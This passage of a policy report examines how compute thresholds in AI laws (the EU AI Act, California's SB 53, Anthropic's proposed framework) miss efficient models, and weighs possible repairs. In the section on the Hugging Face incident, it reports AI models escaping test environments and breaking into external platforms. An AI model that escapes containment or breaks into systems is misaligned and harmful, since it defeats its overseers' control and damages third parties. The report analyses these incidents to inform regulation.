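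Lowering the threshold that far would cover many small companies and university groups, which compute thresholds are supposed to spare. Raising it would keep the number of covered companies manageable, but would exempt models more capable than the ones that originally worried lawmakers. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains can justify either lowering the threshold to hold risk constant or raising it to hold the regulatory burden constant, depending on which the regulator cares about more.

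They add that the threshold doesn't have to fall as fast as efficiency improves. A given capability becomes less dangerous if potential victims learn to defend against it, and models just above the threshold might prove harmless in practice. The capability could also become more dangerous if more people want to misuse it. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months. The European figure has stayed the same since lawmakers agreed on it in 2023.

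### The California report

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe four kinds of threshold that a law could use:

- **The developer**, for example its number of employees.
- **The cost of the model**, for example its training compute.
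- **The model itself**, for example its score on a test of finding software flaws.
- **Its impact**, for example its number of commercial users.

They recommend starting from what the law is meant to achieve. Company size is a sensible measure for a law meant to protect start-ups, while a hacking test is better for one meant to prevent cyberattacks. This is difficult in practice because the measures closest to harm become available last. For example, nobody can count a model's users until people have started using it.

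The group concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. Besides efficiency gains, they cited the shift of compute from training to inference, the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data, and the fact that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. They would prefer to base rules on risk tests and observed impact, but consider neither ready, because there is no agreement on which tests to trust and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. Their position is close to Heim and Koessler's, but they are more doubtful about how long the filter will remain useful.

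The group was also wary of general measures of company size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek did. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. It combines compute with a second measure, but that measure is revenue, so a small company with a very dangerous model would not have to publish a safety framework.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have crossed 10²⁶. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. A European regulator that can study a dozen models closely will not be able to study 300 as closely.

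Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold like this to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It would also fit the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number does, and it would stay current without amendments.

But with a moving threshold, one company's inefficient training run could exempt its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, which was probably an inefficient model, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months earlier. Regulators would also need to know the compute of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

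A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the models it exempts could become more dangerous. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold tied to it rises about 90-fold in three years. A model just below the new threshold would have far more compute and better methods than one just below the old threshold, and could be much more dangerous, yet it would also be exempt. A moving threshold would also be even worse than a fixed one at catching efficient models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than half of Europe's fixed threshold and less than a tenth of the moving threshold that Grok 4 would have set.

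## What did compute thresholds miss in 2026, and how could they be repaired?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on December 4, according to IT之家. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both start at 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the world's strongest models fell below the threshold meant to cover them.

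### What the disclosure leaves out

McCandlish said that some of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Anthropic therefore didn't get below the threshold by counting only pre-training.

But the statement doesn't give totals for individual models, identify which ones exceed the threshold, or specify how compute was counted. If Anthropic distilled a smaller Claude from a larger one, for example, including the larger model's training compute could push the smaller model's total over 10²⁶ FLOP. FLOP counts also don't account for arithmetic precision. Chips usually perform operations on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, so two runs with the same total can take very different amounts of chip time.

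Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, notes that "most" does not rule out higher compute for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks that versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10²⁶, which would make the earlier guess at least three times too high.

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at a much higher figure, roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both figures could be right if Sacks meant only the largest models, or if other developers use far more compute than Anthropic. In the second case, a Claude model that matched a rival trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would be more than ten times as compute-efficient. At an ordinary improvement of 6-fold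 a year, that is a lead of over 15 months. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct. Nesov guesses that Anthropic will pass 10²⁷ FLOP only with a model whose training it has delayed until January 2027.

McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier capabilities less closely than people expected, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, capabilities could rise faster even if training runs stay about the same size. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but thinks rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

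The news also worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI down. Many proposals for one depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN fears that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, though both inputs are also guesses.

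### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

McCandlish blames the reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the models were below it, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report what the models did. This explanation is plausible, but McCandlish says Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so he can't confirm it himself.

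Reporting also depends on more than compute. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. But *California SB 53* (2025) defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), and deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk. A break-in that injured nobody and caused limited damage might not qualify, even if the model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

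California's review, released on November 18, proposes changes that would address both conditions. Governor Newsom ordered it in September, and a state agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the review recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would end the dependence on a compute threshold, and wider incident reporting, which would help with the narrow definition. These recommendations show that the state sees both conditions as weaknesses, but they don't establish whether the threshold, the definition, or both excluded the Hugging Face incident.

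The review also calls for independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would come too late to prevent such escapes.

The EU's experience suggests that a lower compute threshold would not have been enough. The EU already uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, yet OpenAI did not report another incident, involving RubyGems in May 2026, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers.

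OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Legislators will have to decide what "all AI companies" means, since a two-person start-up can hardly follow the same testing programme as OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, also identifies which companies to cover as one of the main open questions.

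### A lower line for large companies

Anthropic had supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but by June 2026 it wanted a lower figure. The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would cover a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

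These developers would have to test their models for four risks (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the two conditions at least once a year. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

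Sacks is the best-known opponent. In October a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked, and Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect the companies they are meant to restrain.

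This would be a strong objection to a rule based on compute alone, but the June framework would exempt nearly all the start-ups that can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that such a run cost about $7 million. With the price of computation halving every two years, that implies about $3.5 million in 2026. Plenty of start-ups can afford that, but a start-up would have to pay for almost 300 such runs a year to reach $1 billion in research spending. A company that builds its products on someone else's model, and trains nothing large itself, wouldn't meet the compute condition either.

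Sacks has a better argument if we focus on the word "eventually." The $500 million figure would rise only with inflation, while a start-up whose AI revenue tripled every year from $20 million would pass $500 million in three years. More companies would come under the rule over time, but by then they could afford a compliance department, and they seem unlikely to make up most of Silicon Valley.

It is less clear whether the leaked bill kept the size conditions. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that it did (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the bill mentions only the compute threshold. If Congress passed a version without the size conditions, Sacks's objection would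 apply in full.

The more serious problem with Anthropic's proposal is that it exempts too much. It covers only developers that meet both conditions, so it would impose no duties on a small company with a very dangerous model, or on a company of any size whose models all stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 was below that threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was too. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

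### A line that falls as methods improve

In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could allow developers to train more capable and riskier models below 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers could respond by lowering the figure on a schedule. If 10²⁶ FLOP was the right line in September 2025, keeping it at the same level of capability would require these figures:

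| Date | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| September 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| September 2028 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |

Anthropic's 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore about what one year of progress would justify at the 10-fold rate, Anson Ho's best guess for current models. A year later it would be too high again. By 2028 the highest column's figure is 37 times the lowest's, so a schedule written into law today would probably be badly wrong within a few years.

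An early version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was meant to work without a schedule. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that this version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much. This is a threshold in effective compute, so a more efficient training method wouldn't take a model out of scope. But by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute, so there was no agreed performance to match, and developers would have had to compare their models with an extrapolation.

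Another approach is to let officials change the compute threshold. A later version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set a new one from 2027. SB 53 only requires a state department to recommend changes each year, also from 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for this but notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress is much slower, so a federal law would have a greater need for an agency that can change the threshold on its own.

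LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends periodic reviews by a designated body with enough information and expertise to update the definition. Getting the information is the difficult part, because a regulator can't adjust a threshold for efficiency if developers keep their compute secret. Until December, for example, California had no public statement from Anthropic that most of its new models were below the threshold.

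### Capability tests

A rule could also apply to any model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The White House's June 2026 executive order takes this approach, using benchmarks that may be classified. Khan (2026) says in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the order is about promoting advanced AI innovation and security.

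Developers can't easily train for a secret benchmark, but they also couldn't predict whether the rule would cover their models. Outsiders couldn't check whether the test measures anything dangerous or whether officials apply it evenly. Uneven treatment is a realistic worry. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. Anthropic's June framework asks for equal treatment of equally capable models and for expedited court review.

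A public test run by independent evaluators would be easier to check, if the evaluators are competent. Anthropic's framework suggests licensing or rating them, and assigning the best to developers at random so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. The leaked bill dropped these protections and let evaluators certify themselves, according to Hashim. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such competition would matter even more if the test also determined whether the law applied.

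Testing every model would be expensive, so a capability rule still needs a first filter, and LawAI considers compute an excellent one. Anthropic expects a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Developers could voluntarily adopt thresholds based on pre-training loss. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that each company commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measures. A company would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. A more efficient training method would reach the limit sooner, so a company couldn't use one to avoid it. But a company could stop pre-training at the limit and keep improving the model with reinforcement learning.

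### What the federal bills need to measure

Congress has several proposals before it, and the best measure for each depends on what it would require. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft that *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* reviews section by section. Like Anthropic's bill, the act would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, so companies need to know early whether it covers them, and a compute figure is useful for determining that.

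The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A finished model has test scores, so this rule could rely much more on capability. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Training compute would be a poor measure of that growth, because a company could keep its compute constant and still make its models several times more efficient each year.

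Public debate about these bills has mostly concerned evaluators, the power to block a model and the fate of state laws. Hashim's comparison of the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's bill covers all three topics but gives no compute or company-size figure for either bill. But whether any of these powers ever apply to a model like the ones McCandlish described could depend on how the bills define a covered model.

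### Compute after training

None of these compute thresholds creates a duty based on inference compute, even though long reasoning can substitute for some training. One practical reason is that a training run ends, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, often on computers the developer doesn't control.

Total inference would also be a poor measure of danger. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it wrote a billion answers a day, it would use 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, mostly on homework, emails and the like. An attacker who used the same model to write ten million tokens would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a five-millionth as much. A threshold on total inference would therefore flag every popular chatbot but not the attack.

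A limit on inference compute per task would target the danger more directly, but to enforce it, a regulator would need to know what individual users were doing. A company that hosts a model could check this, with some loss of privacy for its customers, but people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't report their use to anyone.

Compute thresholds also miss gains from tools. Poetiq's software added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of visual puzzles without any training, so a compute threshold would count its contribution as zero. Rules that govern one model at a time become less effective as more of a system's ability comes from tools, longer reasoning and many copies working together rather than from training.

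### Rules for whole companies

Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) argues that frontier regulation should focus on companies instead of models. A company would come under the rules once its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount, and the rules would mainly concern its procedures and activities. Some rules for particular models and uses would remain but have less weight.

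This approach still works well as training becomes more efficient, because a company that halves the cost of training will often spend the savings on more training. It can also cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's framework uses part of this idea. Its six-monthly risk reports would cover a developer's publicly available models together, along with any substantially riskier models the developer uses internally.

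But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so spending has the same weakness that Bommasani and colleagues saw in any general measure of company size.

Four hypothetical developers show how the repairs differ. Elm is a large AI company that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a dangerous but efficient model. Fir is a start-up that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a harmless model. Hazel is a start-up that used only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a dangerous model. Larch trains no models, but spends $2 billion a year building powerful agent software around other companies' models.

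| Rule | Elm | Fir | Hazel | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP and Anthropic's size conditions | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025, falling 6-fold a year, as of September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Capability test | Yes | No | Yes, if somebody tests the model | Only if the test includes Larch's software |
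| $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's proposal treats Elm and Fir sensibly, which answers most of Sacks's complaint. Larch could have many more users than Hazel, and only the spending rule reliably covers it. Hazel is the hardest case. The falling line would reach 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about May 2027, but by then Hazel's model could have been in use for most of a year. Only the capability test covers it immediately, and a regulator has little reason to test a small start-up's model unless something draws attention to it.

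### Reporting efficiency gains

Reports on training efficiency could provide that warning. California's review proposes part of this by calling for transparency into automated AI research, and McCandlish wants rules to account for how much AI accelerates research. A fuller proposal would require large developers to report how much compute they used at each stage of training and how much their previous method would have needed for the same result.

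Suppose Elm reports that last year's method would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to match its new model. The new method is then 20 times as efficient, well above the usual 6-fold yearly gain but within Ho's 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This would justify lowering the compute threshold and testing smaller models, even though it doesn't prove a breakthrough, because others may soon find or copy the method.

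Developers have good reasons to resist disclosure. McCandlish admits that publishing even a rough figure puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, but thinks the issue is now important enough to justify it. A detailed report could also help a careless competitor catch up. Confidential reports would reduce both problems. Anthropic's framework already proposes giving evaluators unredacted risk reports while barring them from revealing a model's architecture, cost or size.

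Companies could also manipulate the figure. A developer could inflate its reported gain by comparing its new model with a badly tuned old one, or reduce it to avoid attention by choosing a stronger comparison. The regulator would need to set the reference method and the tests in advance, then have an evaluator repeat part of the calculation on small models. Small runs would miss gains that appear only at scale, so the regulator would also need the compute and scores of the full-sized models.
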